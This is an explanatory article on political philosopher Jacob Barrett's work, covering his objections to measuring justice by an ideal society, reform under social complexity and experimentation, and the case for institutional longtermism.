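# Jacob Barrett on institutional reform and the long-term future

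## Barrett's career and his case against measuring justice by an ideal society

Jacob Barrett is a political philosopher at Vanderbilt University who works on social reform, including what makes institutions better or worse, how they change, and how to decide which changes to make. He argues that reformers should not use an idea of the perfectly just society as their guide. With the philosopher Andreas Schmidt, he also argues that the distant future may deserve more weight in judging institutions than in judging individual choices. On his Vanderbilt page, he describes his perspective as long-term and expansive, covering the effects of institutions on other societies, animals and future generations.

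Barrett earned his first degree at Queen's University in 2013 and his doctorate at the University of Arizona in 2020. Arizona's page on him lists his dissertation as "Social Ideals and Social Reform" and his adviser as Gerald Gaus, who also criticized theorizing about ideal societies and wrote *The Tyranny of the Ideal* (2016). According to his curriculum vitae, Barrett worked at Oxford from 2020 to August 2023, first as a postdoctoral fellow and then as a senior research fellow at the Global Priorities Institute, while holding an unpaid fellowship in politics at Nuffield College. He then moved to Vanderbilt as an assistant professor of philosophy, with a secondary post in political science.

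By its own account, the Global Priorities Institute opened in 2018 to study questions that matter to people trying to do the most good, and closed at the end of July 2025. Barrett and two colleagues from the institute edited *Essays on Longtermism: Present Action for the Distant Future* (Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad 2025), which has thirty chapters by supporters and critics of giving the far future a large place in ethics. Oxford University Press published it on 2 September 2025, according to the bookseller Schweitzer Online. Barrett's Vanderbilt page still lists the book without the words "Essays on" in the title.

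### The basic terms

In *Longtermist Political Philosophy*, Schmidt and Barrett (2023) use *institution* to mean a social practice in which rules govern how people's behaviour depends on the behaviour of others. Institutions can be formal, like laws and public policies, or informal, like norms and conventions. A society's *institutional arrangement* is its whole set of institutions, plus the background conditions that affect how they work, such as its technology, population and natural environment.

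In *Social Reform in a Complex World*, Barrett (2020) judges the justice of an arrangement by its outcomes, in two steps. For a minimum wage, someone must first predict its effects on unemployment, prices and the distribution of income. Only then can a follower of John Rawls, a utilitarian or a libertarian say whether the predicted outcome is more just than the present one, and they may well disagree. Barrett invites readers to apply their own standard, and excludes only the view that an arrangement's outcomes have no bearing on its justice. People who value fair procedure can still accept his approach, since fair procedure can count among the things that make an outcome good.

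*Ideal theory* aims to describe the perfectly just society. In 2020 Barrett also counted working out the steps towards that society as part of ideal theory, but in his later work he keeps to the narrower sense. *Problem solving* means finding particular injustices, tracing their causes and proposing targeted remedies, without aiming at an ideal.

*Beneficence* is the promotion of good, and *social beneficence* is the view that how much good institutions do is a central consideration in judging them. In *Social Beneficence*, Barrett (2022) rejects the assumption, common in political philosophy, that justice comes before such considerations. He argues that justice does not override beneficence in principle, and that it does not typically outweigh it either, because so much good or harm is at stake when institutions act. *Longtermism* is the view that improving the distant future is a key moral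 priority (the weak version) or the key one (the strong version). Institutional longtermism applies the same concern to judging institutions.

The argument about ideals concerns justice alone, and nobody needs to be a longtermist to accept it.

### Rawls's claim and Sen's denial

The current debate grew out of *A Theory of Justice* (1971), in which Rawls asked which principles would govern a perfectly just society. He imagined a society whose members nearly all accept and follow a shared conception of justice, and which is free of severe economic, technological or cultural hardship. He took the general facts of human life as given, for example that material incentives motivate people. He claimed that this work comes first because, until theorists have a conception of perfect justice, they have no systematic grasp of the injustices around them.

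Barrett wrote *Ideal and Non-Ideal Theory* (2026), a short guide to the debate, openly as a critic of ideal theory. In it, he identifies three roles for the ideal in Rawls that could explain why ideal theory would come first. The ideal might serve as a measure of which of two societies is more just, as a long-run goal for reformers, or as a way to help settle which responses to injustice are permissible, such as when citizens may break the law in protest.

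Using an ideal society as a measure of justice is different from using it as a goal, though people often conflate the two. A measure ranks societies as they are, while a goal bears on where a society should head. A reform that makes a country more just next year could still make the best achievable arrangement harder to reach. Someone could therefore reject the ideal as a measure but keep it as a goal. Barrett rejects it as a goal too, for separate reasons that concern prediction.

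According to The Philosophers' Magazine, the economist and philosopher Amartya Sen holds in *The Idea of Justice* (2009) that people can judge which of two feasible alternatives is more just without understanding perfect justice. Sen compares this to finding out which of two mountains is higher, which doesn't require knowing the highest mountain in the world.

Barrett shares the conclusion but does not think the analogy proves it. Some comparisons really do depend on an ideal. In a Charlie Chaplin look-alike contest, the better contestant is the one who looks more like Chaplin, and a judge who had never seen Chaplin could not rank anybody. Even mountains can be ranked this way, if the question is how far each one lies from the highest. So the general logic of comparison leaves the matter open. What has to be settled is whether justice is like height or like resemblance to Chaplin. If it is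 like resemblance, the following principle holds:

If we measure justice by an ideal society, the more just of any two societies is always the one that deviates less, in some relevant respect, from a perfectly just society.

Barrett also defends Rawls against the common objection that people can see that abolishing slavery makes a society more just without any theory of the perfect society. The critics are right, but Rawls agreed. He treated the injustice of slavery as a fixed point that any acceptable ideal has to accommodate, and he expected theorists to revise such judgements and their picture of the ideal in light of each other. The claim worth testing is that nearness to the ideal explains why one society is more just than another, whether or not people think about the ideal when they judge. If it is true, theorists who want to get beyond easy cases like slavery have good reason to work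 out the ideal first.

### Closeness as likeness of institutions

In *Deviating from the Ideal*, published in the 2023 volume of *Philosophy and Phenomenological Research*, Barrett (2022) argues that existing criticisms of using an ideal society to measure justice fail, and adds his own, which he calls the redundancy objection. In the 2026 book, he combines this with an older objection to form a dilemma. The dilemma depends on what it means to "deviate less" from the ideal.

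If it means having institutions more like those of the ideal society, a result from economics poses a problem. In 1956 Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster published their general theory of second best. A market has to meet a set of conditions to reach an outcome in which nobody can become better off without somebody else becoming worse off. Lipsey and Lancaster proved that when a market cannot meet all of these conditions, meeting more of them is not necessarily an improvement. A market that fails two conditions can be better for some people, and worse for none, than a market that fails only one.

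The point also applies outside markets. Institutions work in combination, like the ingredients of a drink, and Barrett adapts an example from Sen to illustrate this. Someone whose ideal drink is a gin and tonic may still prefer a rum and coke to a rum and tonic or a gin and coke, even though only the rum and coke has no ingredient in common with her ideal.

His political example, which he compares to one of David Estlund's, concerns bodies that compensate the victims of injustice. On the usual assumption, everybody in a perfectly just society complies with the principles of justice, so there are no victims and no such bodies. A real country could therefore make itself more like the ideal by abolishing the ones it has. Hardly anyone would call that progress, since a country that is not ideal needs those bodies.

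Ideal theorists can answer that the example gets the ideal wrong. In *Agents of Change* (2021), Ben Laurence compares a just society to a body with a good immune system, rather than to one that never meets an infection. His ideal society has institutions that correct injustice and keep it from growing. His view therefore correctly implies that a country that abolished such institutions would be moving away from the ideal.

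Barrett thinks this description suits a goal better than a measure, because a goal should be realistically reachable and a measure need not be. Conceptually, a society with some wrongdoing seems less just than a society with none. The defender can reply that justice cannot require the impossible. We do not usually say that people "can't" do their duty because they are lazy or selfish. But deep and unalterable facts about human nature might make a duty impossible, and so might innocent facts, such as that parents care especially about their own children. It is also unclear whether a standard of measurement has to be achievable. Barrett does not try to settle the dispute, and he does not need to, because redescribing the ideal deals at most with some of the second-best cases, and ideal theorists have a more general reply.

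### Closeness in what matters to justice

The more general reply is to keep the ideal but change how we measure closeness to it. We could compare amounts of oppression instead of lists of institutions. A flawed society that compensates its victims contains less oppression than one that does not, so it is closer to a society with no oppression, even though its institutions look less like the ideal ones. A theorist who is sure of her ideal can give this reply to any second-best case. If the society that seems closer to the ideal is less just, she can conclude that she measured closeness in the wrong respect.

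A useful measure of how far a society deviates from the ideal has to be based on whatever makes the ideal society ideal, whether that is freedom, equality, the absence of oppression or some weighted combination of them. One could instead say that a society deviates from the ideal exactly to the extent that it is less just, but this is always true and explains nothing.

The redundancy objection applies here. To say how far each society is from being free of oppression, the theorist needs an account of how different kinds and instances of oppression add up to a total, which is the hard part. Once she has the totals, she can rank the societies directly, counting the one with less oppression as more just, without referring to the ideal.

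When societies are ranked by their distance from an ideal, the ideal's own score doesn't affect the order. Let *d(x)* be the amount of oppression in society *x*, and let *d\** be the amount in the ideal society, which is the lowest possible. The distance of *x* from the ideal is then *d(x) − d\**. When we compare this with *d(y) − d\**, the distance of society *y*, *d\** cancels out. If one society scores 30 and another 50, the first ranks higher whether the ideal is 0 or 10. For a good such as freedom, the ideal is the highest possible amount and the distance is *d\* − d(x)*, so *d\** cancels out again. The same holds for a weighted score that combines several values, provided that a higher score is always better. We need *d\** only to know how far a society falls short of perfection, which may be worth knowing.

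Barrett also points out that a society is nearer to the ideal because it has less oppression, not the other way around. This is the more damaging part of his objection, because he is testing the ideal theorist's claim that nearness to the ideal explains justice.

A related worry concerns an earlier step, the choice of the ideal. The natural way to choose it is to ask which of several candidate societies best realizes our basic values. But then we can also judge actual societies by those values, without first identifying the ideal. The political philosopher David Wiens made an argument of this kind in 2015, and Eva Erman and Niklas Möller criticized it in 2022. Wiens has since accepted that their criticisms are largely correct and has revised the argument to avoid them, while leaving open that ideal theory might be informative for other purposes. Barrett's own objection is less exposed on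 this point because it doesn't depend on how the theorist chose the ideal. He argues that the ideal is redundant when she measures actual societies against it.

### A value that can be too high or too low

The ideal cancels out because it lies at one end of the scale. The argument would fail only if the ideal lay somewhere in the middle, since nobody could then rank societies without knowing where. Similarly, a doctor cannot tell whether a patient at 36 degrees is healthier than one at 39 without knowing what body temperature is normal.

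So the ideal theorist needs a "sweet spot", some quantity that matters to justice in its own right and whose best level is neither its maximum nor its minimum. To show how odd this would be, Barrett imagines a principle on which a society with exactly five units of oppression is perfectly just, and one with four is less just. He says he has never come across a plausible principle of this form, and that none of the measures of deviation proposed in the literature has this form.

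Some everyday examples look more promising than his. The best rate of income tax is presumably somewhere between zero and 100 percent, but what makes it best is its effect on welfare, equality or freedom, and we can rank tax systems by those effects without knowing the best rate. Punishment is a harder case. People who believe in desert hold that a sentence can be too harsh or too lenient, and they cannot say which of two sentences is more just without some idea of the deserved one. The deserved sentence looks like a real sweet spot, but it does little to support ideal theory, because a judge can have a view about the right sentence for a theft without any picture of the perfectly just society, which would have no thieves if everybody complied with the law.

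Barrett says that ideal theorists carry a burden they have not yet met. He leaves open that somebody will meet it, so he does not claim to have refuted them.

### One benchmark among many

Ideal theorists can fall back on a more modest claim, which Barrett accepts, that thinking about perfect justice sometimes helps us compare societies even if it does not have to come first. For example, if we become convinced that race would not affect people's treatment or prospects in a perfectly just society, then any acceptable standard for comparing societies must be able to explain why such a society is ideal. Imagining that everyone complies can also help, as a simplified model does, by letting a theorist trace what a principle implies without the complications of wrongdoing.

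Elizabeth Anderson, a critic of ideal theory, notes that many different standards would approve of the colour-blind society. A theorist who thinks mainly about that society may pick the standard that explains it most simply and overlook another that fits better with what we believe about actual cases. The risk is like that of basing a scientific theory on a handful of data points. Other critics object that principles of justice exist to deal with conflict and wrongdoing, so a theorist who assumes full compliance leaves out the problem those principles are meant to address.

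Barrett considers one reason the ideal might still deserve special attention. Estlund has suggested that some cases are easier than others to judge intuitively, and perhaps people are good at recognizing perfect justice when they imagine it. Barrett replies that even if this were true, it would not support ideal *theory*, which is supposed to take us further than intuitive judgements can. He concedes that a better account of the same kind might succeed. He recommends that political philosophy treat ideal theory as one research programme among several, without the central place it once had.

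Barrett compares the study of ideal societies with the study of dystopias. A standard of justice has to explain why a dystopia is terrible as well as why a perfect society is perfect, and a theorist can learn something from attempting either explanation. Historical societies and science fiction can serve the same purpose. Judgements about the ideal are therefore the same kind of evidence as judgements about these other societies, though some of this evidence may be worth more than the rest. Barrett admits that it is hard to say precisely how useful ideal theory is, but he sees no reason to rate it above the study of dystopia. We can rank societies by their distance from the worst one imaginable just as well as by their distance from the best.

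## Reform when effects cannot be predicted

Even if reformers do not need an ideal society as a measure, they might need one as a goal. Ideal theorists such as A. John Simmons worry that reformers who only fix the nearest injustice could get stuck, like a climber who wants to reach the highest mountain but does not know where it is. If she only walks uphill, she may end up on a minor peak and have to go down before she can climb any higher.

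In *Social Reform in a Complex World*, Barrett agrees that reformers must think about the long run, but denies that they can know enough about an ideal society to use it as a guide. He holds both views because institutions interact. He is mainly concerned with how laws, norms and background conditions affect one another, whereas social scientists often study interactions between individuals. In Thomas Schelling's model of housing, for example, people who only mildly dislike being in a small racial minority in their neighbourhood can produce stark segregation.

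### Two kinds of complexity

*Combinatorial complexity* means that the effect of two changes together is not the sum of their separate effects. The theory of second best describes one case of this, and Barrett adds others. People respect criminal prohibitions only where there is a norm of obeying the law, and colour-blind policies that seem fair in isolation can entrench racial inequalities that other institutions produce. His main example comes from debates about immigration. More generous welfare programmes and open borders might each make a country more just, but if the country adopted both, so many people might arrive that the programmes would fail.

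Suppose, using invented scores, that a country scores 10 for justice, that better welfare alone would raise the score to 14, and that open borders alone would raise it to 15. Adding the two gains would give 19. But if the reforms interact badly, adopting both could lower the score to 8. Barrett's argument depends only on this being possible and on nobody being able to detect it by studying each reform separately. He does not predict that it would happen.

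*Transitional complexity* means that a change today can make later changes easier, harder or impossible. A reform may create an interest group that defends it, which is one form of lock-in. It may also provoke a backlash, as Prohibition and the Fugitive Slave Act did in the United States. A new voting system affects which laws pass afterwards. Barrett cites some evidence that immigration weakens public support for welfare programmes, so opening a country's borders first might make it harder to improve welfare later.

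To illustrate this, keep the invented scores of 14 and 15 for the single reforms, but suppose that the two now work well together and would score 18. If welfare goes first, open borders follow with probability 0.6. If borders go first, better welfare follows with probability 0.2. The expected final scores are:

- Welfare first: 0.6 × 18 + 0.4 × 14 = 16.4
- Borders first: 0.2 × 18 + 0.8 × 15 = 15.6

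Opening the borders first is the worse option, even though it brings a larger immediate gain (5 points rather than 4). But this result depends heavily on the probabilities. If the second probability stays at 0.2, starting with welfare is better only when the first is above 0.4.

Problem solving would be the perfect method without these two kinds of complexity. Reformers could take on poverty, discrimination and bad schools one at a time, and every solution would add to long-term justice. But because of this complexity, two expert teams could each correctly report that their own reform would help, and the country could drop from 10 to 8 by adopting both. A reformer who always took the largest available gain would open the borders first and end up with less on average.

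Many problem solvers know that reforms can have unpredictable effects. Wiens advises them to avoid bad interactions where they can and to keep future improvements possible, and Anderson treats proposed solutions as hypotheses to test in practice. Barrett thinks they are on the right track but say too little about how to choose between reforms whose long-term effects are unknown.

### What an ideal would require us to predict

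An ideal seems suited to guiding reform when effects cannot be predicted, since it takes every institution and the whole future into account. Barrett defines progress towards an ideal as an increase in the probability of ever reaching it, or a reduction in the time it would take. Making a society more like the ideal is not enough, because a step that does so can also make the ideal harder to reach. Probability and speed can conflict, since a revolution might be quicker if it worked but less likely to work.

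Ideal theorists hold that it is sometimes, though not always, worth giving up some justice now for the sake of the ideal. To know when, a reformer has to predict which arrangements her society could reach, which of those would be the most just, and which changes now would lead there. Barrett argues that we can make none of these predictions with enough confidence to justify a sacrifice.

For the second prediction he relies on Gaus, who argued in *The Tyranny of the Ideal* that errors grow as we consider societies less like our own. Economists who wrongly predict that a higher minimum wage will cause unemployment can correct their model, but nobody can correct a model of a society that has never existed. A mistake about one institution also spreads to predictions about the institutions it interacts with, and the theorist carries those mistakes into the model of the next, more distant arrangement.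 So we should trust a prediction about the minimum wage more than one about the minimum wage and corporate tax together, and trust both far more than a prediction about market socialism. We should trust a prediction even less if it is about an ideal that also removes racial, gender and global injustice.

Gaus took his picture of the problem partly from formal models of rugged landscapes, which have many separate peaks. Gaus (2018) defended the abstraction as a way to distil the problem to its essentials and reach a general result. The models show that improving locally and searching for a distant peak can require different steps, but they cannot show how rugged the landscape of actual institutions is, which is an empirical question.

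Wiens thinks the first prediction is beyond human cognitive capacity, because so many variables affect whether a society could reach a distant arrangement, and they interact in such complicated ways. Barrett adds that we could not make the third prediction even if we knew what the ideal was. To know whether a reform leads there, we would have to forecast how people will respond to it, how others will respond to them, and which inventions and disasters will intervene. He doubts that anybody could have foreseen the printing press or the internet, let alone the institutional changes that followed.

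Forecasting errors grow with time much as they grow with the size of a change. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a forecast depends on ten steps in a row and that we have a 90 percent chance of getting each one right, given that we got the earlier ones right. The chance of getting all ten right is about 35 percent. This leaves out unforeseen events, which Barrett expects to become more likely the further ahead we look.

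In his 2026 book, Barrett supports the claim with research by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, which found that the best forecasters can sometimes make useful social predictions five to ten years ahead but do little better than chance much beyond that. An ideal theorist might reply that she only needs to know roughly which direction to take, which is easier than predicting particular events. But even in the invented example, which has only two reforms, a reformer who could not tell a probability of 0.3 from one of 0.6 would not know which reform to start with.

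Barrett's argument depends on how complex society is. If society were chaotic, so that small changes had wholly unpredictable effects everywhere, deliberate reform would be hopeless and his proposal would fail too. If institutions hardly interacted, problem solving would be enough. He assumes something in between, citing the relative stability of the world, the history of successful reforms and our growing understanding of institutions. These are good reasons to reject the chaotic extreme, but they do not show how far ahead we can predict. Someone more optimistic about social science could reasonably give long-term goals a larger role than he does.

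### Getting better at getting better

Barrett's alternative starts from the fact that people are better at judging what a reform has done than at predicting what it will do. Reformers can try to improve a society's capacity to find and keep improvements, instead of choosing a particular end state to aim for. He calls this capacity *progressiveness*, a term unrelated here to left-wing politics. One arrangement is more progressive than another if it is more likely to keep becoming more just, or likely to do so faster, whatever form the improvements take.

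Progressiveness depends first on experiment, which requires people to be willing to try new rules and able to reverse them. Barrett would judge whether a reform is worth trying by what people might learn from it as well as the good it is likely to do. People usually learn more from a new kind of institution than from a familiar one. They may learn less from a radical change than it seems, because so much changes at once that nobody can tell what caused the result. The results of a small trial, meanwhile, may not carry over to a whole country. Barrett suggests that a fairly modest change on a fairly large scale may avoid both problems.

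The best experiment will therefore sometimes be one that promises less justice in the short term. Barrett rules out morally impermissible experiments, such as those that impose severe risks on people who have not volunteered or whose burdens systematically fall on already disadvantaged groups. He draws on the psychologist Donald Campbell, who was more inclined to act. In *Methods for the Experimenting Society*, Campbell (1991) imagined a society that would tend to start a new programme rather than commission a thorough study first.

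The second part is learning, which requires people to monitor reforms, remember the results and study what has happened in other societies. Free speech and a variety of research programmes also help. The third part is selection, by which Barrett means ways to keep reforms that work and drop those that do not. He calls an institution worth keeping if no feasible change to it is worth trying, counting all the practical benefits and drawbacks and what we would learn. An institution can stop being worth keeping when other institutions change around it, so no single test can show that it will always be worth keeping.

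Barrett does not recommend keeping every option open, because a society that selects among reforms should want the successful ones to become hard to undo, at least while they remain successful. He hopes that well-designed institutions can direct backlash at failed reforms and lock in successful ones. Backlash and lock-in would then aid reform, even though nobody could predict where they would occur.

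### One experimenter or many

Two existing proposals suggest what this might look like. Under *experimental democracy*, which Anderson and others have defended, citizens deliberate and vote on which reforms to try, watch what happens, and then vote on which to keep. They can apply the same method to their voting rules and to how they monitor results, so the system can improve its own progressiveness.

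*Polycentricity* means having many centres of decision making, each with authority over some of its own rules. The states of a federation can try different policies at the same time under a common federal law, and social groups can try different norms. Competition for adherents selects among jurisdictions or rules, and each group learns by watching the others. Elinor Ostrom and other political economists developed the idea, and philosophers including Gaus have taken it up.

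Trying several policies at once makes it easier to learn, since people can compare different places as well as one place before and after a reform. Competition is a less certain guide to justice, because a town may attract residents by being well run or by keeping poor people out. It may also push harms such as pollution onto its neighbours, which is one reason polycentrists want an overarching government, usually a democratic one. Experimental democrats generally want some local variety, along with a vigilant press, protest and legal action. Barrett therefore treats the dispute as a matter of emphasis and does not take a side.

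He also leaves open whether this approach requires people to agree about justice. If they disagree, they may also disagree about whether a reform succeeded, and which reforms are selected will depend on who gets to judge. Some writers nevertheless think that moral diversity drives progress. Barrett's definition of progressiveness cannot settle the question, because it takes some standard of justice as given.

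### Whether progressiveness is easier to predict

Barrett raises an obvious objection to his view. If we cannot work out the ideally just society or how to reach it, we presumably cannot work out the ideally progressive society either. He replies that we do not need to, because reformers can look for particular obstacles to improvement, just as problem solvers look for particular injustices. They can then weigh short-term gains in progressiveness against short-term gains in justice.

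One such obstacle is that politicians have a reason to exaggerate what a reform will achieve so that it passes, and then a reason to prevent anyone from measuring its results, which are unlikely to match the promises. Another is that institutions tend to change in ways that favour the short-term interests of the rich and powerful. We can recognize these problems and try to reduce them without knowing what a perfectly progressive society would look like. Barrett would also see a reason against passing a good but unpopular policy if doing so would damage public trust in the democratic process, since later reforms depend on that process.

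Barrett's reply rebuts the charge that he needs an ideal of his own, but he still needs to predict the effects of reforms. Reforms to monitoring, voting and local government also interact with one another, and a short-term gain in progressiveness could block a larger one. Barrett admits this risk but thinks it is smaller than the risk of pursuing an ideal, because a society that understands its institutions better and can change them more easily is generally in a better position whatever happens next. He claims only that his approach is better than the two alternatives, and doesn't guarantee that it will succeed in any particular case.

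The argument relies heavily on that general tendency, which has exceptions. People who want to make institutions worse can also use knowledge of how they work, and can change flexible institutions more easily. Barrett grants this in the 2026 book, where he puts more emphasis on the framework in which change happens and on whether it tends to push change in a good direction. He also does not specify how much weight to give justice relative to progressiveness, so two reformers who accept his whole argument could still disagree about how much present injustice to tolerate for the sake of learning.

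### A goal that moves

Jeffrey Carroll has defended ideal theory against Barrett. In *Dynamic Ideal Theory*, a doctoral thesis written under Simmons, Carroll (2021) conceded that a static ideal is inadequate because theorists know too little and the social world keeps changing. His reply to Barrett, *Ideal Theory for a Complex World*, was published in *Res Publica* in 2022, according to the directory PhilPeople. Carroll argues there that ideal theorists can cope with complexity in several ways, which succeed to varying degrees but together make a compelling case. For instance, they might describe only some features of the ideal and treat even those as provisional. A static ideal still cannot cope with what Carroll calls a dancing landscape, in which the peaks move as circumstances change, but a *dynamic ideal theory* could, because its defenders would revise the goal as they went.

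In section 3 of the 2026 book, Barrett answers that describing part of an ideal is not much easier than describing all of it. Apart from easy cases like the absence of slavery, whether a feature belongs in the ideal depends on the other features and on what turns out to be feasible. He also argues that admitting the goal will change does not make it a good goal. If a society gives up justice now to approach its current ideal, and then changes its mind, it may find that it moved in the wrong direction and cannot go back. The philosopher Karl Popper had made a similar objection, adding that a society that changed direction would run the same risk again.

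This problem is more serious the harder reforms are to reverse. If they were easy to reverse, following a provisional ideal would waste some time but do little other harm. Carroll's followers could therefore prefer reversible steps, but they would then be doing much of what Barrett recommends. They and Barrett would still disagree about how much an uncertain picture of the ideal should count against a more certain improvement.

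Barrett thinks a reform's chance of leading to a perfectly just society should count for very little. He compares the choice between reforms to a doctor's choice between two drugs. One has a small chance of curing the patient but will probably fail and cause serious side effects. The other will very likely help her a good deal but cannot cure her, and it is usually the better choice. Similarly, a society that lets its regions experiment may be the better one to aim for, even though it may never be perfectly just because some regions will try unjust rules. The comparison makes social reform look somewhat easier to judge than it is, because doctors mostly agree about what counts as recovery and have usually seen the drug tested on other patients.

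Barrett's current position still gives the ideal a small role. When reforms are otherwise about equally good, judgements about which would lead towards the ideal can decide between them. Thinking about an ideal may also suggest new solutions. For example, imagining a market economy in which taxes equalize incomes and people work hard anyway because they believe in equality might prompt somebody to look for smaller problems that a shared ethos could solve. Critics reply that past attempts to run economies without material incentives should make us cautious, and that studying a society with no oppression is a poor way to learn how oppression works. Barrett finds these criticisms strong, but he does not rule out sometimes preferring a less certain long-term goal to a more certain short-term one.

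### Experiments in unjust societies

Barrett's alternative relies heavily on experiments, so it matters whether societies like ours can run them well. Barrett and Buchanan (2023), in *Social experimentation in an unjust world*, are more guarded about this than Barrett was in 2020. They begin by arguing in favour of experiments, which can reduce uncertainty about how to reach a social goal and about which goals are worth pursuing. A community that tries a new way of living may find that it wants something different from what it expected.

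They then describe four challenges. The *information problem* is that an experiment may fail to produce relevant information. The *selection bias problem* is that nobody carries out some of the experiments that would have been informative. The *uptake problem* is that people may not put the results to good use. The *risk problem* is that an experiment may carry unacceptable risks, and it is worst where a failure would be irreversible.

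Barrett and Buchanan argue that certain injustices can make all four worse. For example, officials who ignore complaints from poor districts will misjudge how a policy has worked there. Powerful groups can block trials of reforms that threaten them, hide the results, or shift the risks of an experiment onto people with little say in it. The authors think experimentation might even make a severely unjust society worse.

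They recommend lowering our expectations of experiments rather than giving up on them, and doing more work on the conditions under which experiments are likely to lead to progress. In particular, they want reformers to remedy or reduce the injustices that make experiments less valuable, which they think would help social progress of any kind, not only progress in justice.

This argument may be circular, since societies are supposed to learn how to reduce injustice by experimenting, but must first reduce injustice to experiment well. They can avoid this problem if people can identify and begin to correct some injustices without much experimental evidence, as they could when whole groups were excluded from the vote. The 2020 article describes a trade-off in which reformers sometimes have to accept less justice now in return for more progressiveness. That trade-off is weaker if unequal power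 stops a society from learning, because a reform that makes power more equal can then increase both justice and progressiveness.

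## Why the distant future may matter more for institutions than for individuals

Barrett's case for making institutions better at improving requires reformers to look beyond the next few years, but it does not settle how far ahead. In *Longtermist Political Philosophy*, Schmidt and Barrett consider effects over thousands or even millions of years. They argue that concern for the distant future may be easier to defend as a standard for institutions than for individual choices.

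They start from the usual argument for longtermism, that people in the distant future matter morally, that there may be a vast number of them, and that we can sometimes predictably affect how well their future goes. Economists commonly give less weight to later income, but most philosophers refuse to discount well-being merely because it comes later, or would do so only at a very low rate. At a discount rate of 1 percent a year, one life today would count for as much as about 21,000 lives in a thousand years.

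The philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill estimate that we should expect 100 trillion future people, or about 10,000 for each person alive now, even if humanity never leaves Earth. If we give even a small probability to space settlement or digital minds, their estimates range from 10¹⁸ to 10⁴⁵. Schmidt and Barrett treat these figures with great caution and rely only on the claim that future people probably outnumber us many times over. They add that we have probably missed some ways of helping these people, who cannot vote or buy anything today.

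### The two claims

Schmidt and Barrett distinguish two views:

- *Individual longtermism*: in judging how morally choiceworthy an individual action or project is, we should often give significant weight to its expected long-term effects.
- *Institutional longtermism*: in judging how morally choiceworthy an institution is, we should often give significant weight to its expected long-term effects.

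An option is more *choiceworthy* if choosing it would be morally better, taking into account every moral consideration, including rights and duties as well as good results. "Significant weight" leaves open whether the distant future is the most important consideration or one among several. "Often" is deliberately vague. "Expected" allows for cautious ways of handling uncertainty, such as ignoring very small probabilities.

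These definitions are weaker than those in the 2022 working paper, where Schmidt and Barrett made improving the distant future a key moral priority, or the key one, in building or shaping institutions. They also made their main claim more cautious. In 2022 they held that the case for longtermism is more robust for institutions than for individuals, and in the later version that it may be. The claim is only comparative, so it does not imply that an individual longtermist should work on institutions rather than on something else.

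### Four reasons to expect large effects

States act on a scale that individuals cannot match. The United States federal budget for 2022 was roughly $6 trillion, and the Chinese Communist Party rules about 1.4 billion people. States are also more powerful than their budgets suggest, because they make laws and hold a monopoly on violence.

Institutions also have broad effects. A government with little corruption and sound decision-making will probably cope better with pandemics, climate disasters and international crises alike than one that exists to enrich a small elite. This reason fits well with Barrett's doubts about prediction, since a reformer can improve a government's general competence without knowing which crisis will come next.

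Many institutions last a long time, some by design, like constitutions, and others because they work. They also affect which institutions come later. Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson argue that inclusive economic systems often produce inclusive political systems, which in turn keep the economy inclusive. Where a few people extract most of the wealth, they may capture political power and use it to keep doing so.

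Finally, all these effects may grow. The economist Bryan Caplan has suggested that AI surveillance and longer lifespans could let dictators hold power for a very long time.

Persistence is the most doubtful of the four reasons. Schmidt and Barrett mention *persistence studies*, in which social scientists explain present differences between societies by events hundreds or thousands of years ago, but they also cite several critical reviews of this research. Even a sound finding would be of limited use to a reformer, because it would concern an old institution that turned out to matter, when many others left no trace. Someone founding an institution today does not know which kind hers will be.

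Lasting effects may also be unpredictable. If we knew a constitution would shape a country for 300 years but not whether for better or worse, its long-term effects would give us no reason to choose it. Schmidt and Barrett reply that the most plausible way to affect the very distant future is to make a near-term change that is likely to persist. A reformer would need to predict the change and how long it will last, and could ignore most of what happens in between. But Barrett's own work on complexity suggests that even this is difficult, because an institution that does good now may do harm once other institutions have changed around it.

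### Four objections that institutions may avoid

The usual case for longtermism assumes a strong duty to do good that other duties can sometimes outweigh. Critics have raised several objections to the idea that individuals have such a duty, and Schmidt and Barrett discuss four that may have less force for institutions.

In *collective action* problems, a group can achieve a great deal but each member's contribution seems to make no difference. Factory farming causes enormous suffering, for example, but one shopper who stops buying chicken probably won't change how many chickens farmers raise. Many longtermist goals may also need collective action, and one function of institutions is to organize it. Institutions do not solve every such problem, since states themselves still have to cooperate on issues like climate change.

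Some philosophers reply that the shopper has a tiny chance of making a large difference, because her purchase might be the one that tips a supplier into ordering fewer birds. But anybody who relies on this reply must be willing to act on tiny probabilities, which can lead to strange conclusions. Schmidt and Barrett describe a choice between saving 100 lives for certain and taking a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving a quadrillion. The expected number of lives saved by the gamble is:

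10⁻¹² × 10¹⁵ = 10³ = 1,000

If every life counts equally, expected value theory ranks the gamble ten times higher than the certain rescue, even though the gamble will almost certainly save nobody. Many people find this ranking *fanatical*. An individual who donates to an AI safety organization may be making a similar gamble, but an institution usually has a much better chance of success. A government with a one-in-a-thousand chance of saving a million people would also save 1,000 lives in expectation, and few people would call it fanatical for trying.

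Another objection is that a duty to do good demands too much. If trillions of future lives are at stake, an individual might have to give up nearly all her own projects for their sake. This worry is less serious for a ministry, which has no personal projects to give up. Institutions may also reduce the total burden on individuals by dividing up the work. But they still burden people through taxes and rules, and Schmidt and Barrett leave open whether longtermist institutions would demand more of people than other institutions do.

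The last objection concerns partiality. Most of us think we may care more about our friends and family than about strangers, but a legislator who wrote laws to favour her friends would be corrupt. Impartial concern for future people therefore seems to suit institutions better than individuals. This argument does not rule out a state favouring its own citizens, and the paper leaves open whether it may.

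In the 2022 working paper, Schmidt and Barrett concede that some of these objections may still apply to individuals who try to reform institutions. A citizen campaigning for a pandemic agency may have almost no chance of success and may have to sacrifice a great deal to try. The moral case is therefore stronger as a standard for judging institutions, or as guidance for officials who already have the power to change them, than as advice to citizens about how to spend their lives. It also only removes objections to a duty of beneficence, so it gives nobody a new reason to care about the distant future and will not persuade someone who rejects that duty for other reasons.

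### Thousands of years or millions

*Medium longtermism* concerns roughly the next few thousand years, and *full longtermism* millions or billions. The economist Tyler Cowen has suggested the shorter period because humanity may not survive much beyond it. If the risk of extinction were one in a thousand every year, we would have about a 37 percent chance of surviving 1,000 years and less than a 1 percent chance of surviving 5,000.

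Full longtermists focus on preventing extinction because extinction is the clearest example of a lasting effect. They need two disputed premises to conclude that institutions should give great weight to preventing it for the sake of the very distant future. One premise is that a future with more happy lives is better. On some views in population ethics, the branch of ethics concerned with how many people should exist, extinction would be bad only for the people alive at the time, and the absence of later generations would be neutral or even good.

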